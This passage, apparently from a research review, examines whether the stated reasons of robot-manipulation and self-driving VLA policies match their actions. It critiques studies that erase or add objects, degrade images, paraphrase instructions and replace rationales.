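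In the conflict test, where the instruction and the cue named different tasks, none of the seven policies completed the cue's task. Qian and colleagues read this as the policies giving priority to language, but warn that it may partly reflect a limited ability to follow cues. It may also reflect which scene each run used. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 90.7% of conflict runs. But in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, when the instruction on an Object scene named a different object, OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in at most 1% of episodes and nearly always did the scene's usual task instead. If the instructions in the conflict test had called for something other than the scene's usual task, that weakness alone would have limited its score to about 75%. So the instruction probably named the usual task in most runs, and the cue named another. In that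 case, a policy that ignored both the instruction and the cue on Object scenes would have scored close to 100% for following language and zero for following the cue.

The Goal suite is different because OpenVLA-OFT carries out 97% of swapped instructions there, so a zero would be real evidence that the instruction outweighs the cue.

### Notes as physical objects

Qian and colleagues gave policies no instruction and showed them text cards, signs and codes, either as objects in the scene or drawn onto the camera image. The policies completed the cue's task 35.4 percentage points less often when these kinds of cue were objects. They may have been using the drawn cues but been unable to read the objects, or an unfamiliar object on the table may have disrupted what they would have done from habit. Testing a blank card of the same size would distinguish these explanations.

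The real-robot test has the same gap. An arm running π0.5 stacked cups when it was instructed to follow a note that described cup-stacking. It also stacked them when it was instructed to stack cups and the note said to stop. The paper doesn't report the number of runs. It also doesn't describe any run with a blank note, and a policy that stacked cups whenever they were in view would have produced both results.

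## Do driving policies' reasons track objects added or removed?

Recorded drives are plentiful, and image editors can now remove a truck from one without leaving an obvious gap. Researchers can therefore edit a recorded scene, rerun a driving policy on it, and check whether the policy's stated reason changed, whether its path changed, and whether the two are still consistent. Except where noted, the tests below are open loop, so no car drove the new path.

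### Erasing the object that the reason cites

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA and two Alpamayo models on recordings of real driving published by NVIDIA. They had each policy write its reason for a scene and picked out the object it cited, such as a stopped truck. They kept the scene only if the phrase referred to a single physical object, since a reason like "the lane is clear" names no object that could be erased. Software then found the object and traced its outline in every camera frame where it appeared, and people corrected the outlines.

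Erasing an object from a video can leave traces of it, such as its shadow, so Manalu and colleagues compared three editing tools. Five people rated 100 edited clips each on a scale of 1 to 5, judging how realistic the clip looked, how completely the object was gone, whether its shadows and reflections were gone too, and whether the rest of the picture was intact. The best tool, ObjectClear, averaged 4.61, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. The researchers also inspected the finished edits and discarded any with remaining traces, such as the red glow of taillights from an erased car. This left 157 erased objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The sets differ because the policies often cite different objects in the same scene.

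Each policy then generated a new reason and a new path from the edited video. None of the new reasons cited the erased object, but the paths did not always change with the reasons. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's stated manoeuvre before the edit was a nudge to the right, because a stopped truck blocked the left side of its lane. After the edit, it was a nudge to the left, because of a vehicle entering from the right. The two paths were nearly the same, so at least one of the statements misdescribes its path. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and it could be a handful of the 157 cases or half of them.

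The result for the reasons is also weaker evidence than it looks. A captioning program with no connection to the steering could pass this part of the test by naming the most noticeable object on the road and, once that was erased, the next most noticeable. A reason that no longer mentions the erased truck shows that the text depends on the image. Testing whether the truck affected the driving requires looking at the path and making a comparison that the study lacks, such as erasing an object that the reason didn't cite.

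That comparison matters because these policies react to very small changes in an image. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added camera noise too faint to measurably affect Alpamayo-R1's accuracy, but the wording of the reason still changed in 18.1% of scenes. When a truck is erased from an image, some of the change in the reason may likewise come from the editing itself.

The car's recorded motion also stayed the same. If the car had been braking for the truck, its recorded motion still included that braking after the truck was removed, so a policy that reads past motion could reasonably keep slowing down.

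### Does the path go to the stated side?

Manalu and colleagues also ran a simpler check on unedited scenes. Whenever a reason committed to the left or the right, they looked at which side the path ended on:

| Policy and recordings | Path ended on the stated side | Gap between the median endpoints of "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM (city drives) | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
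| AutoVLA, NVIDIA's recordings | 66 of 74 (89%) | not reported |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA's recordings | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's recordings | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Alpamayo's reasons predict which side its path takes about as well as chance. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction carries almost no information about where the path goes.

There is a problem with the measure, though. They took the side from the sideways position of the path's last point, and roads bend. A car that just stays in its lane for a distance d, on a bend of radius R, ends up to one side of its original heading by about

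d² / 2R

At 10 metres per second, Alpamayo's 6.4-second path covers 64 metres. Over that distance, a bend with a radius of one kilometre, which a driver would hardly notice, moves the car 2 metres to the side. At 20 metres per second, it moves the car 8 metres. A nudge within the lane is much smaller, a metre or two at most, because *Alpamayo-R1* defines it as a temporary offset that doesn't cross a lane line.

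*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example from Alpamayo 1.5. The stated manoeuvre was a nudge to the left around a trash bin that stuck out into the lane. The path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so the endpoint check would count it as a contradiction. But the path did match the stated manoeuvre, because the lane bent to the right and the car moved 1.5 metres to the left within it, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of centre.

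This happened in other cases too. Yu and colleagues had four AI judges decide whether each path matched the reason given for it, first from the raw path alone and then with the car's position in its lane added. On 21 of the 74 pairs that people had labelled consistent, at least one judge wrongly called the pair inconsistent from the raw path but got it right with the lane position. In 16 of those 21, the two measures of sideways movement differed by a metre or more.

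NVIDIA defines a nudge as temporary, which causes a separate problem. If a car moves around a bin and returns to the centre of its lane within 6.4 seconds, the last point of its path won't show the nudge. This may explain the 0.01-metre gap better than curvature does, since left and right bends should roughly cancel over many scenes and leave the nudges visible. Measuring the largest offset from the lane's centre anywhere on the path would deal with both problems.

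AutoVLA's much better score may partly reflect what its reasons describe. A gap of 7 metres suggests turns and lane changes, which are large enough to survive a crude measure. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction. If the instruction is to turn left, the text and the path can both follow it without the path following the text. (When Manalu and colleagues edited AutoVLA's reasons, changing the content moved the path less than deleting the text did, which fits this explanation.)

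Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, report nearly the opposite for Alpamayo-R1. In their 300 runs, every stated nudge matched its path, but only 62.1% of stated stops did. They give numerical rules for stopping, slowing and turning, but none for nudging. The perfect score suggests a lenient rule, and neither it nor the 49% figure is reliable.

The human labels in Yu and colleagues' study are better evidence. An annotator with the video, the path and a view from above judged whether each path carried out the stated manoeuvre. Among 100 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 that were accurate, safe and coherent, the path matched the reason in 74 cases and failed to in 26. The labels cover speed as well as direction. The scenes came from a simulator built from real drives and were chosen for variety, so 26% isn't a rate for ordinary driving, and one person labelled most of the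 pairs. Still, the mismatch between reason and path seems to be real, though a good deal smaller than the endpoint check suggests.

Road curvature can't explain the truck example, because both paths follow the same road and the bend cancels out when they are compared.

### False stated causes and unstated real ones

Suppose a policy slows down for a pedestrian at the kerb and also, for no good reason, for a parked van with a bright advert on its side. Its stated reason is "Slow down for the pedestrian." When an experimenter erases the pedestrian, the stated reason changes and the policy plans a faster path, so it passes the test. The test misses the van's influence because the experimenter erased only the object that the stated reason cited.

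Removing a cited object tests whether a stated cause is real. A biasing-cue test asks whether a real cause goes unstated. As probabilities, the two tests estimate

p(object influences the action | the text cites it)

and

p(text cites the object | it influences the action)

which can be very different numbers. If three objects influence the path in every scene and the sentence always names exactly one of them, the first is 100% and the second is 33%. Alpamayo's reasons are typically one sentence about one cause, so the second number may be low even for a policy whose every statement is true. No score on the removal test, however good, would rule out an influential sticker or advert.

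Both kinds of failure are easy to miscount when nobody measures what influenced the policy. In the case of false causes, Yu and colleagues found that 43 of 150 reasons from Alpamayo 1.5 relied on something the images didn't support. One cited a lead vehicle directly ahead that was actually in the next lane. That reason gets the vehicle's position wrong, but it could still explain the driving correctly if the policy misplaced the vehicle and slowed down for it. The robot that grabbed a hammer after labelling it a screwdriver was wrong in the same way. To find out whether the vehicle affected the driving, someone would have to erase it from the images and see whether the path changed.

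Omissions have the reverse problem. Mayumu and colleagues counted 94 runs in which a pedestrian was within 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, but the stated reason didn't mention one. They call this a critical blind spot. A person on the pavement behind the car will usually have no effect on its path, and leaving them out of the explanation is then correct.

To find ordinary objects that influence a driving policy but are missing from its stated reasons, a test has to erase every object in turn, whether or not the reasons cite it. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do They See?*, but measured only changes in the path. They erased each detected object separately from 210 city scenes, making 3,062 edited images, and measured how far the average path of Alpamayo 1 moved. Erasing a traffic light moved it by 0.48 metres on average, and erasing a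 car moved it by 0.35 metres. In one scene, erasing a tennis racket moved the path more than erasing any other object. In another, erasing a pedestrian who had already crossed moved it more than erasing one who was stepping into the car's way.

Panda and colleagues didn't compare these effects with the stated reasons, so whether Alpamayo's reasons ever mentioned the racket is unknown. The racket's apparent effect may also be noise. When they repeated the runs with three random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects ranked in a scene's top three stayed there. The average scene had about 15 objects, so random ranking would keep perhaps a quarter of them in the top three. The ranking is therefore better than chance, but too unreliable to show that a particular object affected the policy. They also blanked every camera except the front one and gave the policy a single still image, which is much less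 input than it normally gets.

It would not be hard to turn this object-removal experiment into a biasing-cue test that uses cues already in the scene. An experimenter would need to run more trials per object, add a sham edit for comparison, and read the policy's stated reasons. They would then select the objects whose removal shifts the path more than the sham edit does, exclude those a good driver would also respond to, and count how often the stated reasons mention the remaining objects.

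### Adding a hazard

Foutter and colleagues added objects instead of removing them. They took 66 driving scenes from Germany and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to add one hazard to each forward camera image, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. They designed each hazard to require a change in both the stated reason and the path. Like a biasing-cue test, this method plants something in the input, measures the action and codes the text. But a fire on the road is a legitimate cause for the car to act differently, so there is no reason to expect a policy to leave it out of its stated reasoning.

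Gemini also judged the results. It was given the original and edited images, the policy's output for each, a top-down view of both paths, and a table of the differences in position and speed, but was not told what the hazard was. It scored the reason, the path and their agreement from 0 to 2, and only a 2 counted as a response. The reason earned a 2 if it correctly identified the hazard and stated a sensible intention. The path earned a 2 if it changed clearly in a sensible way, such as braking or steering away. Agreement earned a 2 if the reason and the path were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

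Their own planner, which they had trained with a reward for consistent reasoning, responded in its path in 31.8% of scenes and in its reason in 18.2%. The two agreed in 7.6%. The table converts the published percentages into scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's percentages fit 65 scenes rather than 66. The last column gives the number of scenes in which both would respond if the reason and the path had nothing to do with each other:

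| Planner | Path responded | Reason responded | Both, in agreement | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foutter and colleagues' planner | 21 | 12 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Same planner, rewarded only for accurate paths | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Same planner, rewarded by a general AI judge | 14 | 6 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 1.7 |

For Foutter and colleagues' planner, 16 of the 21 path responses lacked a stated reason that the judge accepted as matching. Some of those 16 may still have come with a reason that fully identified the hazard but failed on agreement. If every reason that fully identified the hazard fell in a scene where the path also responded, 12 of the 21 responses had one. So between 9 and 16 lacked a full stated reason, and some of these may have included a vague mention of the hazard, which scored 1 and didn't count.

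Alpamayo 1.5's path responded to an added or removed object in 10 scenes, but 7 of those responses lacked a matching reason. Its stated reasons responded in 11 scenes, which would have been enough for all 10 path responses to have a match. The opposite failure was just as common. In at least 8 of those 11 scenes, the reason correctly identified the hazard, but the judge did not accept the path as matching. In one, a cyclist appeared on the road and Alpamayo's stated plan was to yield, but its path steered without slowing down.

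The last column is more worrying. In all four planners, agreement was only slightly more common than expected if the reason and the path responded independently. The comparison isn't exact, because agreement requires more than the reason and the path both responding, so the real overlap may be larger. Publishing scene-by-scene scores would show how much larger.

Foutter and colleagues rightly use the output on the original scene as the baseline, but they don't test a harmless edit, such as a painted-in litter bin on the pavement, or run the unedited scene a second time. Paths vary from run to run, and a random change will sometimes be a slowdown or a swerve away from the hazard. A judge shown a fire and a slower path could easily attribute the slowdown to the fire. Without those controls, some of the 21 path responses may be due to chance, in which case the explanation would have been right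 not to mention the hazard.

The choice of judge is also a concern because Gemini painted the hazards into the scenes, scored the responses and supplied the labels behind the planner's training reward. The planner may therefore have learned to write reasoning that Gemini scores highly. Foutter and colleagues tuned the judge's instructions on separate scenes that people had scored, but they don't report how closely its scores matched people's on this task.

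The sample is small as well. Foutter and colleagues describe their planner's agreement rate as 1.6 times Alpamayo's, which is 5 scenes against 3. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 3% to 17% for their planner and from 2% to 13% for Alpamayo. They call the results a directional signal, since none of the planners had been trained on AI-generated images.

No one tested whether the planners could detect the hazards, so the low scores may partly reflect missed hazards. A perception probe would help most in scenes where the path changed in response to the hazard but the stated reason didn't.

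### Blur, noise and fog

Degrading the whole image is cruder than adding or erasing an object, but it is easy to do, so the samples can be much larger. It is also closer to a biasing cue in one respect, because blur on a lens changes nothing on the road. But it doesn't favor a particular action, so nobody can tell in advance which way a blurred image should push the car.

Mayumu and colleagues blurred Alpamayo-R1's front camera images and covered a tenth of each with a rectangle. In 221 of 265 usable runs, both the path and the stated reason changed, which they class as faithful. In 38 runs, only the path changed, which they class as a silent failure. Only the reason changed in 5 runs, and neither changed in 1.

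The label "faithful" is generous, because the reason changed about as often when the path stayed the same (5 of 6 runs) as when the path changed (221 of 259, or 85%). Six runs are very few, but nothing here suggests that the reason changed because the path did. The model's reasons also varied without any blur when Mayumu and colleagues ran each of 100 unblurred clips with three random seeds. The reasons were not all the same for 88 of those clips. They don't report how often the path changed between seeds, so it isn't clear how many of the 259 changed paths were due to the blur.

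*Lost in Fog* handles this better. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run, so any difference between the clean and degraded versions comes from the image. They applied eight kinds of degradation to 1,996 scenes, again with Alpamayo-R1. They counted a reason as changed if even one word differed, and a path as changed if it moved by more than 5 metres:

| Degradation | Reasons changed | Paths moved more than 5 m |
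|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Faint noise | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Bright | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Heavy fog | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Moderate noise | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Dark | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Heavy noise | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Severe noise | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The 5-metre figure is the square root of the summed squared distances at the path's 64 points, so the typical gap is 5/√64, or about 0.6 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj wrongly describe the 5 metres as enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. The average error against the human driver's path also rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres under severe noise. Many of the moved paths were probably acceptable alternatives.

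Reasons and paths tended to change together. The path moved by 21.8 metres on this scale when the reason changed and by 4.1 metres when it didn't. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using a changed reason as a warning that the path has become unreliable, but they acknowledge that the link is a correlation. The text and the path both depend on the same images, so noise can disturb both without either affecting the other.

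By their figures, changes to the image moved about 7,000 paths by more than 5 metres across all eight conditions. In 35% of those cases, roughly 2,500, the stated reason stayed word for word the same, so a person reading only the text would have had no sign that the path had changed. Some of those reasons may still have been true, since "keep distance to the lead vehicle" fits more than one path.

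A reason can change when noise is added to the image without acknowledging the noise. Neither study counted how many reasons mentioned poor visibility, but Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that the model described the lane ahead as clear with essentially the same confidence whether the image was clean or corrupted. In their example, the original reason was to keep a distance from a vehicle directly ahead. With the noise added, the text no longer mentioned the vehicle, and the new reason for keeping to the lane was that "no critical agent needs attention".

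## Do object placement, wording and past motion go unmentioned?

Most of the driving tests recorded both a sentence and a path for every run, but tests of object placement, instruction wording and past motion have rarely recorded stated reasoning alongside the robot's actions. Researchers have measured how these cues change the actions in tens of thousands of simulated runs, and the changes are often large, but most of the policies they tested don't write any reasoning. The evidence on whether the cues go unmentioned is therefore indirect, and comes from how they change the action and what a policy's text could say about them.

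*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 105 papers on robots and other agents that use language to act. In 97 of them, the researchers changed the language component and reported an effect on behaviour. Such tests show whether words influence actions. A biasing-cue test also checks whether the words report an influence from another source. None of the five kinds of evidence that Guo and colleagues counted covers this.

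### Policies that return to an object's old place

A policy can easily succeed at the standard LIBERO tasks from memory. Ide and colleagues found that in six of the ten Object tasks, the target is in exactly the same place in all 50 starting layouts, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. A policy can score well on these tasks by learning one destination for each.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, moved the objects further. Policies that had succeeded more than 90% of the time then nearly always failed, although π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite. The policies seemed to be relying on memory. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing that the instruction asked for, the arm closed on the air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm took the soup.

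A moved object may simply be harder to reach, however. Ide and colleagues dealt with this by shifting the target 4 to 12 cm and keeping only the placements where a separate policy succeeded at least 75% of the time. Every policy in this table carried out ten movements between one look at the cameras and the next:

| Policy | Standard layouts | Target moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2% | 89.5% |
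| SmolVLA, trained on LIBERO-Plus data | 98.5% | 61.0% |
| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| π0 | 87.3% | 12.9% |

The number of movements a policy carries out between looks greatly affects how well some policies handle moved targets. When π0.5 carried out 50 movements at a time, its success with moved targets was only 40.2%. X-VLA stayed at about 22% whether it carried out 10 or 30. An experimenter who uses placement as a cue therefore has to hold this number constant and report it.

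Further training can also make a policy rely more on an object's usual position without changing its score in standard layouts. On one task, Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 on extra demonstrations with the target in its usual position. Success in the standard layouts stayed at 100%, while success with moved targets fell from 93.3% to 34.7%.

In LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues found that adding distractor objects barely lowered the success of five of the policies they tested, including π0, while moving the target lowered it a lot. In LIBERO-MOR, a larger test, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance. Distractors lowered success the least, but even with them the policies kept only 78% of their normal success on average. Neither benchmark reports whether the arm went for the distractor, so the results can't distinguish a distractor that attracted the arm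 from one that got in its way.

Overall scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen since then. The training method in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8%, about two points above π0.5, but its gains didn't extend to large rearrangements of the scene.

### How a policy can name the bowl and miss it

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, give the best account of what happens inside a policy when it returns to a familiar place. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which is close to what a cue test needs to measure the policy's choice. In their main comparison, they swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, so that the wrong object stood in the familiar place. Five of six policies almost always closed the gripper at the familiar place. π0.5 usually did too, but it reached the requested object in its new position in 42 of 200 runs.

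That result could mean that either the scene or the object's name triggered a habit. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went where the scene's usual task would have taken them. π0, π0-FAST and, in most runs, π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had been in training, so for these policies a word like "butter" partly indicates a location.

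π0.5 did this even though it seemed to have located the object. Zhang and colleagues measured attention, the weight that the model gives to each part of the image as it processes a word. After an object had moved, the weight that π0.5 gave to its new position while processing its name was 6.4 times the average for the image. They then blocked parts of the network in turn, using a stricter count under which the untouched policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 runs:

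| What they blocked | Runs that reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 29 of 200 |
| The image part reading the instruction | 0 of 200 |
| The action part reading the instruction directly | 64 of 200 |

The instruction affects the action by two routes, which conflict once the object has moved. The route through the image links the object's name to its current position, while the direct route links the name to its old position. In the original scenes, both routes lead to the same place. Blocking the direct route there did no harm, as the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs.

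Zhang and colleagues' result shows how stated reasoning could go wrong, although they didn't study it. If such a policy also wrote text based on what it sees in the image, it could write "reach for the bowl", draw a correct box around the bowl, and still send its arm to the bowl's old place. Because the sentence gives only the goal, someone reading it alone could not tell that the policy had chosen the destination from memory.

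The more detailed format of embodied chain-of-thought would let a reader check the stated reasoning against the arm's motion. If the text places the object's bounding box to the right of the gripper and the arm moves left, the reader can see the mismatch without access to the network. The text would still give no hint of why the arm moved left.

The text and the arm's movement may instead both be wrong. *OneTwoVLA* (2025) describes a policy that sometimes misstated where the food was in a cooking task and then reached for the place it had named. If the wrong location came from memory, the text would describe the movement accurately but omit the memory that led to it.

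Training makes an admission unlikely in either case. The software that labelled the examples for embodied chain-of-thought described one recorded run at a time, so it would not produce a phrase like "where the bowl usually stands", which requires comparing many runs. The labels therefore give a policy trained on them no example of a sentence that would count as admitting a placement cue.

### Has anyone read the text when the scene changes?

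The closest test on a manipulation policy appears to be by Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*. They changed the pixels of the camera images in DeepThinkVLA, a policy that writes a chain of thought before it acts, and compared its text and actions with those from the clean images. They didn't move any objects. They calculated these adversarial changes from the model's internals to disturb it as much as possible.

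Across 3,000 comparisons, larger changes in the text went with larger changes in the action. The correlation was 0.44, so the size of the text change accounts for about a fifth (0.44²) of the variation in the size of the action change. As Trinh and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the change in the text caused the change in the action, because the model produced both from the same altered image.

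Running this comparison with a moved bowl would need little new equipment. LIBERO-PRO supplies the layouts, DeepThinkVLA already runs on LIBERO, and the policy's choice can be recorded when the gripper first closes. Coders would check whether the reasoning text names the bowl, gives its correct position, and refers to a usual or remembered place.

### How much does equivalent wording change?

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the ten instructions in the Goal suite, where the scene gives no clue to the task. They varied the verb and the object separately, so "turn on the stove" became "fire up the stove" in one version and "turn on the cooktop" in another. All seven configurations that they tested did much worse:

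| Policy | Original wording | Paraphrased | Share of failures on a different path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 92.5% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 91.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 95.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, four times as many tasks | 96.1% | 63.7% | 90.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 86.3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 92.2% |
| π0.5, only the action expert trained | 78.6% | 39.1% | 79.5% |

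Renaming objects caused most of the drop in success. Success was 20 to 51 percentage points lower when the paraphrase renamed the object than when it kept the original name. Indirect requests also lowered success, to around 48% for questions and hints. This is weaker evidence of a wording bias because the set includes "Is the stove heating up?", which a person might reasonably answer without touching the stove. Synonyms are fairer cues because they leave the task unchanged.

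The effect is much smaller where the scene itself shows what to do. According to *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), giving OpenVLA-OFT a paraphrase lowered its success by 10.4 points on Goal but by only 1.0 to 3.0 on the other three suites, which is within noise. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) went further and replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π0.5 still completed 72.8% of the Long tasks and 46.9% of all tasks. (It did about as well with Qian and colleagues' visual cues and no instruction, which is another reason to doubt that it was reading them.)

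The choice of paraphrases also affects which policy looks best. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the highest average on LIBERO-Plus ranked fourth on LIBERO-Para, where success rates ranged from 51% to 82%.

Some policies react to words that carry no meaning for the task. Ide and colleagues found this because LIBERO-Plus adds its own settings to the end of 85% of its instructions. A policy might be told to put the soup in the basket "followed by view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381". Removing this text raised the success rates of two SmolVLA models by as much as 51.7 points. The other eight models changed by at most 8.2 points, so the benchmark's results on placement probably hold for most policies. On the ordinary Object tasks, adding two neutral words to the instruction cut one SmolVLA model's success rate by 76 points.

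That model did respond to its instructions. When Ide and colleagues gave policies the instruction for a different Goal task, every policy they tested carried out the new task at least 75.8% of the time and never the original one. A policy can therefore respond to the meaning of an instruction and still fail because of two words that don't change that meaning.

### A wording effect may have no target

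All these figures measure drops in task success, which don't necessarily show bias. A biasing cue pushes the policy toward a known option, which a synonym usually doesn't do.

Kim and colleagues conclude that paraphrases make policies misidentify the task, because most failed runs strayed further from the average successful path than any successful run did. But that distance doesn't show that the arm was heading for the wrong object, since it may not have been heading for any object in particular.

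Kurihara and Sunamoto (2026), in *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion*, checked this on two tasks in a scene with two bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. They replaced the word "stove" or "cabinet" in the instruction and recorded which bowl the gripper of GR00T N1.7, an open policy from NVIDIA, came close to. These are the results when the instruction asked for the bowl on the cabinet:

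| Word used for the cabinet | Runs | Approached the right bowl | Approached the other bowl | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Five synonyms, such as "sideboard" | 250 | 223 | 0 | 169 |
| Three made-up words | 150 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The synonyms reduced completions by almost a third, but the arm never went to the other bowl. Of the 81 failed runs, the arm approached the right bowl in 54 and neither bowl in 27. In those 54 runs, the policy interpreted the word well enough to choose correctly but then carried out the movement badly. The explanation "take the bowl on the sideboard" would therefore have accurately described its choice in most of the failed runs.

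This comes from one policy and two tasks, so it doesn't refute Kim and colleagues' conclusion for the seven configurations they tested. It does mean that a drop in success can't be used to measure a shift in action. A wording cue has a target only if the changed word suggests one of the options without naming it, as in "the cups left on the table". The distractor instructions in *LIBERO-MOR*, which add competing text to the command, may come closer to having a target. At their mildest, they reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% of its normal success and another policy, AVA-VLA, to 1.6%, while the other five policies kept roughly 60% to 73%. The benchmark scores only success, so it is again unknown whether the arm went where the extra text indicated.

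### Why a wording effect is hard to admit

The policy can list a sticker among the objects in view, but no object corresponds to the difference between "left" and "set". The word appears in the text because embodied chain-of-thought starts by restating the instruction. It would appear there whether or not it had any influence, so a coder would have to disregard that line and look for the influence in the rest of the text.

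For the coder to count the influence as acknowledged, the policy would have to write an odd sentence, something like "I am going left because the instruction contains the word 'left', although it means 'remaining' here". That sentence describes how the policy processes language, whereas the reasons in its training data are about objects, positions and plans. A person would struggle with this too, since few of us could say which synonym had influenced a choice.

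Comparing the stated reasons from two runs is more informative than reading either one alone. If the policy outputs "the left cup is nearer" for one wording of the instruction and "the right cup is nearer" for another, given the same image, then the wording has changed the stated reason as well as the action. At least one of the statements is false. An experimenter who compares the runs can detect this influence, but a user who sees only one run can't.

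Some systems put a separate planner in front of the action module. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one in which the planner restates the instruction in its own terms, so the action module never receives the original wording. Any effect of wording must then pass through the plan, and an experimenter can see it by comparing the plans produced from different phrasings. Each plan would still specify only what to do, without mentioning that another wording would have produced a different plan.

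### Copying the last action

Past motion affects policies that learn by imitation. Well before reasoning VLAs existed, researchers used the term "copycat" for a policy that repeats its previous action instead of responding to the scene. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposes two conditions for this: the demonstrator's successive actions must be strongly correlated, and the policy must be able to recover earlier actions from its input.

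Driving meets both conditions. Suppose a demonstration contains 30 seconds of waiting at a red light and then 10 seconds of driving, with ten decisions per second. A policy that always repeats the demonstrator's last decision gets 398 of the 399 decisions after the first right, missing only the one when the light turns green. This looks like near-perfect driving in training, but on the road the policy copies its own last decision, so once it stops it never starts again.

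Removing past actions from the input doesn't solve the problem, because two successive camera frames show how the car has been moving. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that policies commonly learn to recover their past actions from such frames. It also cites several studies in which policies given a history of images drove worse than those given only the latest one. Other researchers had called this problem "inertia" or "causal confusion". It persisted after those early systems, and *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) introduces a new simulator and benchmark to measure it.

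A copycat policy's unfaithful explanations would be unusually hard to detect. For those 30 seconds at the light, "stay stopped for the red light" is true, fits the action, and gives the human driver's reason, but the policy is stationary because it is copying its previous action. That action becomes wrong only when the light turns green. If the text then reads "resume speed since the light is green" and the car stays put, a reader can see the conflict. But if the policy has also learned to repeat its last sentence, the text and the action will agree and both be wrong.

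### What happens when someone replaces the reason?

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether driving models' paths depend on their written reasons. The models receive two seconds of camera images, the car's recent motion and a navigation command. On one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the written reasons with rationales that called for incompatible behaviour, and repeated this while hiding different parts of the input. Alpamayo 1.5's path never changed, and OpenREAD's path stayed the same whenever the model received the images.

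In that scene, something other than the stated reason determined where Alpamayo would go. The images, the recorded motion and the command could each have contributed, but the unchanged path doesn't show how much. This is also only one scene, and Alpamayo 1.5's path did move slightly when Manalu and colleagues edited its reasons. It would be safer to say that the text has little influence on this model's path than that it has none.

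The rest of the benchmark tests whether models can tell which objects matter. Chembu and colleagues labelled the objects in 850 real driving scenes as active if removing them would change what the car does, dormant if they could soon come to matter, and distractors if neither was true. They used these labels to make 7,285 questions. The ten driving models scored 6.8 points higher on questions about active objects than on questions about distractors, while three general-purpose models scored 6.5 points lower. Chembu and colleagues take this as a sign that driving models tend to treat eye-catching objects as causes.

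That tendency would distort a biasing-cue test by producing false admissions. A model that readily calls a parked van important might name a planted distractor even when it had no effect on the path, and a coder would count that as an admission. The sham runs would show how often this happens. Past motion, by contrast, may go unmentioned even when it does affect the path. The benchmark's candidate causes are other road users, traffic controls and obstacles, so "the car slowed down because it was already slowing down" could not be a correct answer. A model that learns to explain driving in those terms has no obvious way to mention the car's past motion.

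### Past motion as a cue

Recorded motion is awkward as a cue because some of it ought to matter. A car travelling at 15 metres per second can't be stationary a moment later, so a policy has to take its present speed into account. The cue has to lie further back. In a simulator, the experimenter could bring the car to the same point, at the same speed and in the same direction, in two ways:

- In the cue run, the car brakes for an obstacle that is now well behind it, then holds a steady speed for the last half-second.
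- In the sham run, it holds that steady speed throughout.

The scene ahead is the same in both runs, so a good driver would continue the same way in each. If the policy plans a shorter path after braking, the earlier motion has biased it towards slowing down, and the difference in planned distance measures the size of that bias. Coders would then check whether the stated reason mentions the earlier braking or cites something on the road instead. The simulator renders both approaches, so the images match the recorded motion, as they would not if the experimenter edited only the motion record.

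The result would also show how far the braking left in the car's recorded motion could explain the unchanged paths in the object-removal tests.

### Policies that remember earlier events

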